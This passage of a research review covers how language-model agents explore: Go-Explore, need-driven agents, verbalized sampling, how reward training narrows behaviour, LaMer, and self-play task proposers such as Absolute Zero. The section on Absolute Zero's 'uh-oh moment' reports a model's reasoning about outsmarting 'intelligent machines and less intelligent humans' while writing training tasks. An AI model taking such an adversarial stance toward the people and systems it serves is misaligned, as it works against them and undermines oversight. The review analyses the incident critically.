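An agent can also explore badly because it finds a promising state and then fails to return to it. Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning algorithm, addresses this by keeping an archive of the states the agent reaches. It repeatedly picks a saved state, restores it, tries some actions from there and saves any new states it reaches. The original version chose actions at random and used hand-written rules to decide which states to keep and revisit.

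*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) gives these decisions to GPT-4. The model reads the archive and picks the most promising state. It then chooses actions, using a list of the ones it has already tried from that state. Finally, it decides which new states are interesting enough to keep.

They tested this on three kinds of problem, each with a clear goal. In the Game of 24, the agent has to combine four numbers to make 24. In a grid world called BabyAI, it has to put one object next to another. In the Cooking Game, it has to prepare a meal while finding its way around a maze of rooms. The table shows how often the agent succeeded when they removed parts of the design:

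| | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| All three of these changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| No list of tried actions | 33% | 72% | 72% |

Each figure for BabyAI and the Cooking Game comes from 25 runs, so the gap between 84% and 72% is only three runs and could easily be chance. The effect of random actions is much too large to be chance.

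The list of tried actions mattered most in the Game of 24. A solution takes only three steps, so the agent keeps returning to the same few states and needs to know what it has already tried. The list is similar to the summarised history in the button game, but in the Game of 24 it apparently helped by itself.

The comparison with other agents is less clear. In the Cooking Game, the full design's success rate was 36 percentage points higher than that of ReAct, the next best agent. Lu, Hu and Clune gave every method the same number of steps in the environment, but their design makes extra calls to the model to pick states and filter the archive, and this extra computation may explain some of its advantage. A fairer test would let ReAct make the same number of calls, using them for more attempts or longer reasoning.

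The advantage also varied between models, all of which are now old. With Llama 3 400B, the design solved 98% of the Game of 24 problems, compared with 68% for the best alternative. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 86%, compared with 80% for an agent that reflects on its earlier attempts, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The design also assumes that the agent can restore any state it has saved. This is easy in a simulator and often possible when the agent works in a folder, where the scaffold can keep backups, but the agent can't undo actions such as sending an email.

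### Giving the agent needs

*Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called D2A. Unlike the models in the potion game, D2A has less reason to repeat an activity it has just done. It plays Alice, a character who lives in a simulated house and has 11 needs, including food, comfort, social contact and spiritual satisfaction. Each need has a current level and a target on a scale from 0 to 10.

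At each step, the scaffold lowers some of the levels at random, since people get hungry and tired again. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, turns the numbers into descriptions such as "nearly starved" and proposes three activities. It then predicts how each would affect Alice's needs and picks the best. After the simulator describes what happened, the model updates the levels.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measure how far Alice is from her targets:

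dissatisfaction = Σ max(target − level, 0)

If her level of social contact is 4 and the target is 9, this need adds 5 to the total. A need at or above its target adds nothing. So if dinner has already met her need for food, a second dinner can't reduce her dissatisfaction, but a phone call to a friend can.

GPT-4o judged D2A's activities more human-like than those of three other agents in 66% to 85% of comparisons. People checked 19 of these comparisons, and GPT-4o agreed with them on all 11 where they had a strong preference. D2A also reduced dissatisfaction more than the other agents did when Alice's needs started at random levels, but it had no significant advantage when every need started at 5. Only D2A was given descriptions of the needs being measured.

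Agents can behave like people without varying their behaviour much, because people have plenty of routines. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) measured variety more directly, using eight agents in a simulated town. Three evaluators rated the diversity of the agents' behaviour from 0 to 5. The basic design scored 2.73, and adding simulated emotions raised the score only to 2.88. A module for wandering thoughts raised it to 3.93, while the credibility rating hardly changed (4.21 to 4.27).

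After a failed job interview, agents without wandering thoughts typically took a walk or talked to a friend. An agent with wandering thoughts might remember a book about animal protection and visit an animal shelter. This suggests that loosely related ideas in an agent's context can add more variety to its behavior than emotions can, though the study had only three evaluators.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

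A much simpler method is to divide the possible answers into groups and sample from each. *SimpleStrat* uses it to counter a model's tendency to repeat one answer, such as choosing rock 99 times out of 100 when asked to play rock, paper, scissors. On a set of questions with many correct answers, the method covered up to five times as many valid ones.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose asking the model for several answers (five in their standard prompt) and a probability for each. A designer can push the model towards unusual answers by asking only for those with a probability below, say, 0.10.

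#### Why this might work

They trace the lack of variety partly to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that were equally correct, raters tended to favour the more typical text. If training rewards this preference, then among equally good answers the model's probabilities become

p_trained ∝ p_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here p_base is the probability before this training, α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

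Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and, for illustration, that γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 78%, 17% and 5%, so the model mostly gives the first answer, though it can still produce the other two.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a model's most typical reply depends on the form of the request. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one familiar joke, while the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied set that resembles what the model learned in pretraining.

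#### How much it helps

Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, according to an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Both methods produced 30 texts per topic, so the gain didn't come from generating more of them. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
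|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, but the probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories.

The standard version reduced quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although larger models lost less, so the claim that it adds variety without lowering quality is too strong. Versions with step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests avoided the loss and improved quality in larger models. The larger models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions.

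*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested verbalized sampling independently and found less favourable results. It used simple questions with many answers and let models give up to 100. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when just asked to list them all, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively.

Most of GPT-4o's drop seems to come from where the request is placed. The original prompt puts its instructions in the system prompt, and GPT-4o covered only 76.3% when the plain request was in the system prompt too. So for short factual answers, asking for a list probably matters more than asking for probabilities.

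#### Could an agent choose tasks this way?

An agent could list five possible tasks with probabilities and then pick one at random. If it always picked the most probable, it might well go back to writing prime checkers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues didn't test this, but they had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions with each method. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on another model's solutions to those questions.

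The smaller models' average accuracy on maths tests was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling. More varied questions therefore led to better results here, and plain lists achieved about two thirds of verbalized sampling's improvement over questions written one at a time.

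It's less clear how long such gains would last in an agent that keeps choosing tasks for weeks. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods which diversify a small set of answers start to repeat themselves in long searches. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling weren't enough to fix the sameness of generated book reviews and code. An agent would probably still need a record of its past tasks to avoid repeating them.

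### When variety improves results

*PRISM* (2026) argues that an agent is unlikely to find a rare but better solution if its repeated attempts follow the same path. But *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that most evaluations measure either diversity or quality, so they can't show whether an agent gave up one for the other.

A simple illustration shows why this matters. Say an agent has ten attempts at a problem, and its familiar method has a 60% chance of being right for it. If the method always gives the same result on the same problem, ten attempts are no better than one, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose it instead tries ten different methods, each with an independent 5% chance. It now succeeds with probability

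1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The agent has become ten times as varied and does worse. If it tries the familiar method once and then nine of the others, the probability is

1 − 0.4 × 0.95^9 ≈ 0.75

An agent should usually keep its best option and add new ones. Variety helps most when a repeated attempt would fail in the same way and the alternatives have a reasonable chance of working.

In a similar result from Yang and colleagues, MLEvolve searched more widely than Codex but ranked poorly. This is some of the best evidence on a recent model, because both scaffolds used GPT-5.5, but the agents had the same time limit rather than the same number of model calls. No published study seems to compare Voyager, Intelligent Go-Explore and D2A on current models with equal computation.

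### Does the designer do the exploring?

Much of the exploration in these designs arguably comes from the person who wrote the prompt and built the archive. Voyager's prompt supplies the aim, the preference for novelty and the form of the tasks. It also rules out building, placing, planting and trading, partly because a text-only system couldn't check the results. Voyager built a house only when people guided it. Its own curriculum could not choose that task, although building is a large part of Minecraft for many players.

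D2A raises the same problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the needs to suit the environment and that this may leave out more complex motives. None of Alice's 11 needs is specifically a need to find something out. If she opened an unfamiliar book, the reason would have to be joy or spiritual satisfaction.

One can reply that every agent's goals are limited by how it is made. People didn't choose to get hungry or bored, but we still say they choose what to cook and which book to read. The objection would also apply to a model trained to be curious, since training would only move the designer's influence from the prompt to the weights. If any such influence disqualified an agent, no agent could count as exploring for itself.

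This reply seems right, but it doesn't establish how much a particular design leaves to the model, which experiments can help measure. In the Cooking Game, the archive with random choices never succeeded, while ReAct succeeded in about 56% of runs without the archive and 92% with it. Both the designer's archive and the model's judgement therefore contributed.

Showing that a model has its own inclination to explore would be harder. One test would keep Voyager's scaffold but replace the request for novelty with an instruction to perfect a single skill. If GPT-4 followed that instruction just as readily, its wide exploration would mainly show that it follows instructions. Whether the model is inclined to explore or is following instructions doesn't matter to someone who only wants an agent to find more in Minecraft.

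## Training agents to explore

Prompts and scaffolds leave a model's weights unchanged, so its old habits remain when the prompt or scaffold changes. Training can change the habits themselves, but the usual kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent only for final success, may narrow its behaviour.

### Why rewarding success can narrow behaviour

GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem. In the simplest case, a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

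advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The two successes get the same credit whether they used the same method or different ones, so the reward does nothing to preserve a second method. A working method that is already common appears in more of the successes, so training makes it even more common.

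Suppose a model has two methods for a set of 100 problems. Method A solves 70 of them and method B solves the other 30, but the model can't tell which problem needs which, so it picks a method at random each time. Training makes it pick A more often because A succeeds more often. Say it ends up picking A 98% of the time. The share of problems it solves at least once is then:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
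|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 75.5% |

The trained model does clearly better with one attempt but much worse with ten, because it hardly ever tries B on the 30 problems that need it.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a maths answer that a program confirms is correct.) If each method is the only way to solve some of the problems, and the model uses the same mix of methods for every problem, then any training that raises average first-attempt success must make at least one problem less likely to be solved.

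The proof depends on both conditions. The model could improve on all the problems if it learned to recognise which ones need B, or if it had a method at least as good as the others on every problem. To show that the original model must overtake the trained one after enough attempts, Liu must also assume that the hardest problems depend on methods with below-average success. The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore too strong as a claim about language models.

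### What happens to real models

Yue and colleagues reported such a reversal in language models in 2025. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports a small one in Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on olympiad maths problems. First-attempt success rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The trained model was still ahead at 64 attempts, and on an easier test, MATH500, it was ahead even at 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when results with many attempts hardly improve, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the model could already reach.

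Zhou attributes the losses to problems that the original model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. Their advantages are then all zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Updates from other problems still change the weights and may erase the rare solution.

To test this, Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems that the original model had failed in all eight new attempts. First-attempt success then reached 29.0%, and success within 256 attempts reached 73.0%. Ordinary GRPO had therefore lost solutions unnecessarily. The evidence on where it lost them is less reliable, because Zhou counts about 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 in the whole set.

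Agents that act over many steps may benefit more from training. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A run then succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and 64 attempts include a success only 6% of the time. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, a run succeeds about 11% of the time, and 64 attempts almost always include a success. Before training, the model could already take each step, but it had almost no chance of completing the whole task in a single run.

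Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found some evidence that reinforcement learning lets agents solve problems they couldn't solve before. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool and counted how many of 100 test questions it could answer at least once in 64 attempts. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, training gained five questions and lost one, raising the total from 77 to 81. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On questions with two independent searches, training also gained five and lost one. A combined split at least as uneven as ten gained and two lost would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so training probably has a small effect. On maths problems, which weren't part of the training, the model gained three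 and lost three.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer advantage. On four interactive benchmarks, agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew. But when each attempt allowed only a few turns, their lead shrank, and on some tasks the original models did better.

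Zhu and colleagues compared the actions that a trained and an untrained Qwen3-4B chose in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game. Just after a mistake, however, it chose better in about two thirds of situations in both. The training seems to have taught the agent to recover from failure more than to choose well from the start, which would explain why it needs more turns to show its advantage.

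### What goes wrong in a button game

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues examined why models explore badly and then tried to correct it through training. They used Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters and are now old. Most experiments were button games like the ones Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-4, but with 5, 10 or 20 buttons and 50 rounds.

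They measured greediness by the share of buttons that a model tried at least once. With ten buttons and reasoning before each choice, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The share stopped rising after about ten rounds because the models kept returning to the best button they had found. With 20 buttons, even the largest model tried only 45%, although leaving some untried is more reasonable when trying them all would take 20 of the 50 rounds.

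Schmied and colleagues also tested for frequency bias, the tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the context, even if it earns little. They gave the models histories of random choices, with the last choice repeated up to 100 times. The 2B model then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it was very greedy instead. The researchers suspect this bias comes from pre-training. A similar bias might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated failed recipes in the potion game, but the 27B result suggests larger models are less prone to it.

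#### Knowing and doing

The researchers tested whether the 27B model could act on what it knew by asking it to write out the UCB method, calculate each button's score and then choose. Its calculation identified the correct button in 87% of rounds, but in those rounds it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

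These two choices differ only when UCB picks an untried button, so the gap between knowing and doing seems to be largely the model's failure to try new buttons. The percentage may also make the problem look more varied than it is, because UCB picks an untried button every round until the model presses one, and the same omission can count as an error dozens of times.

### Training on the model's own reasoning

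Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model reads the instructions and recent history, writes up to 256 tokens of reasoning and ends with a choice. It then receives the button's reward, or a penalty of 5 if its text contains no valid choice. Training adjusts the probability of the whole text, including the reasoning, to increase the average of

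min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) · A) − 0.05 · KL

The ratio is the text's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping it removes the incentive to change the probability by more than 20% in one update. KL measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. A is the advantage, which here depends on the total reward from that round to the end of the game. A choice can therefore be credited with later successes, including those that come from finding a better button.

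After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, despite falling early in training. Regret fell for both models. When the history contained ten or fewer repetitions, the 2B model's rate of choosing the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but the rate stayed high when there were many repetitions.

The method also worked in noughts and crosses, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The 2B model's average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent and from −0.95 to 0 against a strong search program.

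The reasoning seems essential. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model without it, the model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned. Doubling the token limit to 512 brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model.

#### Adding ways to explore

The trained model still left about half of the buttons untried, so the researchers tested seven more ways to encourage exploration. These included occasional random choices, a summary of the history, and asking the model to correct itself. Trying every button once at the start was the simplest addition and helped most. With it, the 27B model nearly matched UCB. This suggests the model could use information about the buttons fairly well but failed to collect it.

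Another addition gave the model a bonus of 1 each time it tried a new button during training. This bonus was large, since the buttons' average rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it raised the share of buttons tried only from 50% to 70%. Both additions rely on a fixed list of options, which open-ended work rarely provides.

### Learning from experts and from varied tasks

A model can learn to explore by copying a method already known to work well. Schmied and colleagues recorded the bandit algorithm UCB playing many games and fine-tuned a model on its choices. One version of the examples contained only the choices, and another also included the calculations in words. Models trained on either version had about the same regret as UCB. *EVOLvE* (2024), by Nie and colleagues, had earlier studied teaching models from the choices of optimal bandit algorithms, and it supplied the button games that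 Schmied and colleagues used.

An optimal algorithm exists for simple bandits but not for most tasks people give agents. PAPRIKA (Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes a model on records of interaction from many tasks, so that it can learn strategies that carry over to new ones. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object that methods based on stored records are limited to imitation.

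The model that copied UCB performed about as well as UCB, but imitation can narrow what an agent is able to do. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on expert examples for the same training questions they had used for reinforcement learning, the number of dependent-search questions it could answer fell from 77 to 73. Whether imitation helps probably depends on how well the examples fit the tasks the agent will later face.

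### Rewarding an attempt for what it teaches

Jiang and colleagues propose LaMer, a training method that doesn't need examples of good exploration. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting state, stopping when it succeeds. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. It can read both in later attempts, and training rewards a reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

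The agent learns to maximise reward across the whole sequence:

J(θ) = E[ Σ_n γ_traj^n · Σ_t γ_step^t · r_t^(n) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, and r_t^(n) is the reward at step t of episode n, counting both from zero. γ_step reduces the value of later rewards within an episode, and γ_traj reduces the value of rewards from later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the inner sum, for a single episode. LaMer's default γ_traj is 0.6, so a success in the second episode is worth 60% as much as one in the first.

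Suppose an agent has two episodes and can either guess or investigate. If it guesses, it succeeds 40% of the time in each episode and learns nothing from failure. If it investigates, it succeeds only 20% of the time in the first episode, but what it learns gives it a 90% chance in the second. Ignoring γ_step, the two strategies are worth:

- **Guess:** 0.4 + γ_traj × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.24 γ_traj
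- **Investigate:** 0.2 + γ_traj × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.2 + 0.72 γ_traj

The 0.6 and 0.8 are the chances that the first episode fails and a second takes place, for guessing and investigating respectively. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours guessing, which succeeds in the first episode with probability 0.4, compared with 0.2 for investigating. With γ_traj at 0.6, guessing is worth 0.54 and investigating 0.63, so LaMer favours investigating. The two are equal when γ_traj is about 0.42.

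#### Results

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Minesweeper and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. The comparison is with GiGPO, the best of the four ordinary methods they tested:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
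| Minesweeper | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the other agent on the first attempt but much better by the third, as in the example. The other agent hardly benefited from more attempts, solving 73.4% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt and 75.2% within three. If it had the same 73.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, three independent attempts would have solved 98% of them, so it must have kept failing the same tasks.

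Only part of LaMer's gain comes from gathering hidden information. In Sokoban, the agent can see the whole board from the start, yet LaMer solved 12 percentage points more puzzles within three attempts. It must also have learned to plan better after a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' behaviour was by sampling several runs of each task, grouping identical ones and calculating the entropy across the groups. The original model's runs were the most varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the variety, and LaMer preserved more of it. On Minesweeper, ordinary training narrowed behaviour but raised first-attempt success from 4.5% to 52.0%. The original model's variety helped it little there, since it solved only 8.6% of the boards even with three attempts.

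To test transfer, the researchers trained agents on four types of household chore in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. On tasks that involve cooling an object, agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks with two objects, they succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. The new chores take place in the same text world as the training chores. The LaMer agents also did better on the chores they had trained on, so part of the difference may come from greater general skill rather than from a strategy for exploring new tasks.

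#### What the method needs

LaMer's agent did best on Minesweeper when it read only its reflections, solving 80.5% of boards. It solved 74.4% when it also had the full record of earlier episodes, and 69.5% when it had only the record. This fits the earlier results in which GPT-4 explored better with a summary of its history.

Training took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of episodes, because each episode has to wait for the one before it. The method also assumes that the agent can start again and receives feedback on whether it succeeded. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would have been the better choice for Minesweeper and Webshop when only the first attempt counts.

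### Is this curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that trying more things isn't enough. One of them is Schmidhuber, who proposed the compression reward. They point out that a language model in use is a fixed function from its context to probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, making more attempts or retrieving old notes changes the function's input or how the scaffold samples from its output. None of these necessarily makes the agent better at predicting its environment. In their view, a curious agent has to:

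- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions from what it observes during the episode
- choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions
- keep the improvement after the observations have left its context

For open-ended work, they add that the agent must also choose for itself what to investigate.

A curious agent studying a new material would work out what each possible experiment should show under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that best tells the hypotheses apart. An agent that wrote down many different hypotheses and tested them in any order would look like it was exploring widely, without being curious in this sense.

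Voyager isn't curious by this standard, even though it explored Minecraft widely. It stores programs that worked, but it doesn't score predictions about the game or choose tasks to improve those predictions. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet the standard by itself either, because it usually updates the weights only after an episode ends, too late to affect what the agent investigates during that episode.

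#### Agents that learn from their context

One objection is that models adapt without any change to their weights. A model that has read the results of 50 button presses can predict the next result better than one that has read none. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet their first two conditions, but argue that it doesn't make the agent act in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears once the observations no longer fit in the context.

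The fixed function seems to be the weakest part of Amayuelas and colleagues' argument. A computer running UCB also follows a fixed program, and it learns by updating its stored counts and averages. Their definition allows for this kind of learning, since an agent may keep its predictions in notes or written hypotheses. They say WorldLLM, for example, meets all four conditions without changing any weights. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether agents seek out information and retain what they learn.

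The evidence on whether agents seek information is mixed. Gemma 2 27B usually avoided untried buttons, even after calculating that it should press one. But in the ten-round game that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, o3-mini favoured uncertain options more than people did. Amayuelas and colleagues include a similar preference in their test for acting to learn. If two actions have similar value for the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one. Their claim that current agents explore only "stochastically" therefore looks too strong. It also goes beyond their own rule that, when a system's workings are hidden inside a model, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

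LaMer provides evidence that an agent can retain what it learns without changing its weights. In tests, the version that kept only its reflections could no longer see its earlier moves, but it still used what it had learned from them. Those reflections stay in the context, though a scaffold could easily save them to a file. LaMer's training rewards success at the task, not better predictions, so it encourages an agent to investigate a minefield to win but gives it no reason to investigate anything that wouldn't help it win.

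Rewarding an agent directly for learning is harder. Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), as described by Amayuelas and colleagues, trained an agent to choose the actions that most improved the predictions of a model that learns only from its context. This method worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment, which rules out most tasks involving files and code.

Amayuelas and colleagues also suggest a way to test for learning without looking inside a model. Before and after a controlled set of observations, the agent predicts how its environment will respond. If it is learning from the observations, its errors should fall more than those of a second agent that didn't receive them. Most current benchmarks record only what an agent achieves, so a high score could come from what it learned during the run or what it already knew.

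## Training models to propose tasks

LaMer teaches an agent to explore tasks written by someone else. Other researchers also have a model write the training tasks, mostly because good ones are expensive for people to produce. Several groups began deliberately training models to generate tasks in 2025, the same year that Nachkov and colleagues suspected models had never been trained to do this.

The usual design has two roles, a proposer and a solver, and repeats four steps:

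1. The proposer writes a task.
2. A checker, often an ordinary program, rejects the task if it is malformed or impossible.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and the checker scores each attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the solver on these scores and rewards the proposer for tasks of a suitable difficulty.

As the solver improves, the old tasks become too easy to earn the proposer a reward, so it has to propose harder ones. The proposer and solver can be two separate models or one model with a different prompt for each role.

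### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Every task concerns a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Take a program that returns the smallest number in a list. With the input [4, 2, 9], its output is 2. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

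- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that works. Here [2, 5] is as good as [4, 2, 9], because Python only checks that the program returns 2.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short message about the program, write the program. Python also tests the answer on examples the solver hasn't seen.

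For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use banned modules (such as those for random numbers) or give different outputs on two runs. For induction, the proposer receives an earlier program and writes ten inputs and the message.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, when the proposer had to write a new program, they showed it some of its own earlier tasks and asked for something different.

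#### The learnability reward

The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

| Solve rate (s) | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues explain that a task teaches the solver little if the solver always succeeds or always fails at it, and they say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most reward. But the formula gives its highest possible reward, 0.875, to a task solved only once in the eight attempts they use to estimate s.

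The small number of attempts corrects for this, however, because the solver will usually fail a very hard task all eight times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

This is about 0.07 for a task with a 1% chance of success and 0.50 for one with a 50% chance. It peaks at about 0.65 when p is 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks the solver gets right about one time in four. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the best value of p would drop to about 0.06, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the tasks become.

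The reward is meant to estimate how much the solver will learn from a task, but it only measures how hard the task is now. If the solver practised a task for a long time and its success rate stayed at 25%, it would have made no progress, but the reward would still be 0.75.

#### Results

The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on code tests, and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests even though the training tasks were all about programs. The average of its two final scores, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected.

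That comparison isn't quite fair, since the other model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the same version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for the other model and 46.7% for Qwen's own assistant version. So Absolute Zero roughly matched models trained on human problems without using any itself. Larger code models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points.

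How much of this came from training the proposer? Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out, using the general 7B model, which began at 39.8%:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8% |
| No reward for proposing | 45.4% |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 43.8% |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3% |

So the model made about 80% of its improvement even when it was only prompted to write tasks and never rewarded for writing good ones. The remaining 1.4 points come from a single comparison on one model and could partly be chance.

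Training the proposer helped more in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), where the solver has to turn a word problem into mathematics and write code for it. One accuracy measure fell from 81.6% to 75.1% without proposer training and to 72.9% without a stored set of earlier problems. In both studies, removing the earlier tasks hurt performance more than leaving the proposer untrained. This fits the evidence that a record of past tasks helps an agent vary its choices.

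#### The "uh-oh moment"

The Llama model's reasoning while writing one task included the aim of designing an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from this model and say that such systems still need oversight.

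The passage is less mysterious given that the prompt asks for a difficult puzzle to use as an IQ test, and training rewards the proposer when the solver fails most of its attempts. A small model may simply have exaggerated these instructions. It would help to know how often the same model wrote such things before training, and whether they became more common during training. Even if this harmless explanation is right, the incident shows that a proposer's reward can favour an adversarial attitude to whoever has to do the task.

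### Exploring first, then writing the task

Running a Python program shows what it returns. Proposing tasks for an agent's environment, such as a shop's database, is harder because the proposer doesn't know at first what the environment contains. A task to return a particular order is impossible if the order doesn't exist. Two systems from 2025 deal with this by having a model explore the environment before it writes tasks.

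In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B try out the tools in four environments: calculation, web browsing, and customer service for a shop and for an airline. The model then wrote tasks, each with an instruction, a function that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. The system kept only the 5.2% of tasks whose function accepted the solution and rejected all three failures.

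Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, used a different model, Qwen-Plus, to explore and write the tasks. It first explored broadly, then followed up on what seemed promising. It then turned the record of this exploration into tasks, each with a reference solution. The system removed near-duplicates and ran the solutions in the environment to find tasks that couldn't be done. Because Qwen-Plus had already found the answers while exploring, it could set tasks that the model in training could not yet solve.

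| | Self-Challenging Agents | AgentEvolver |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen-Plus |
| Model trained on them | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B |
| Evidence that a task is solvable | Example solution passes the task's own checking function | Reference solution runs in the environment |
| Scoring of attempts | The checking function | Qwen3-235B, using the reference solution |
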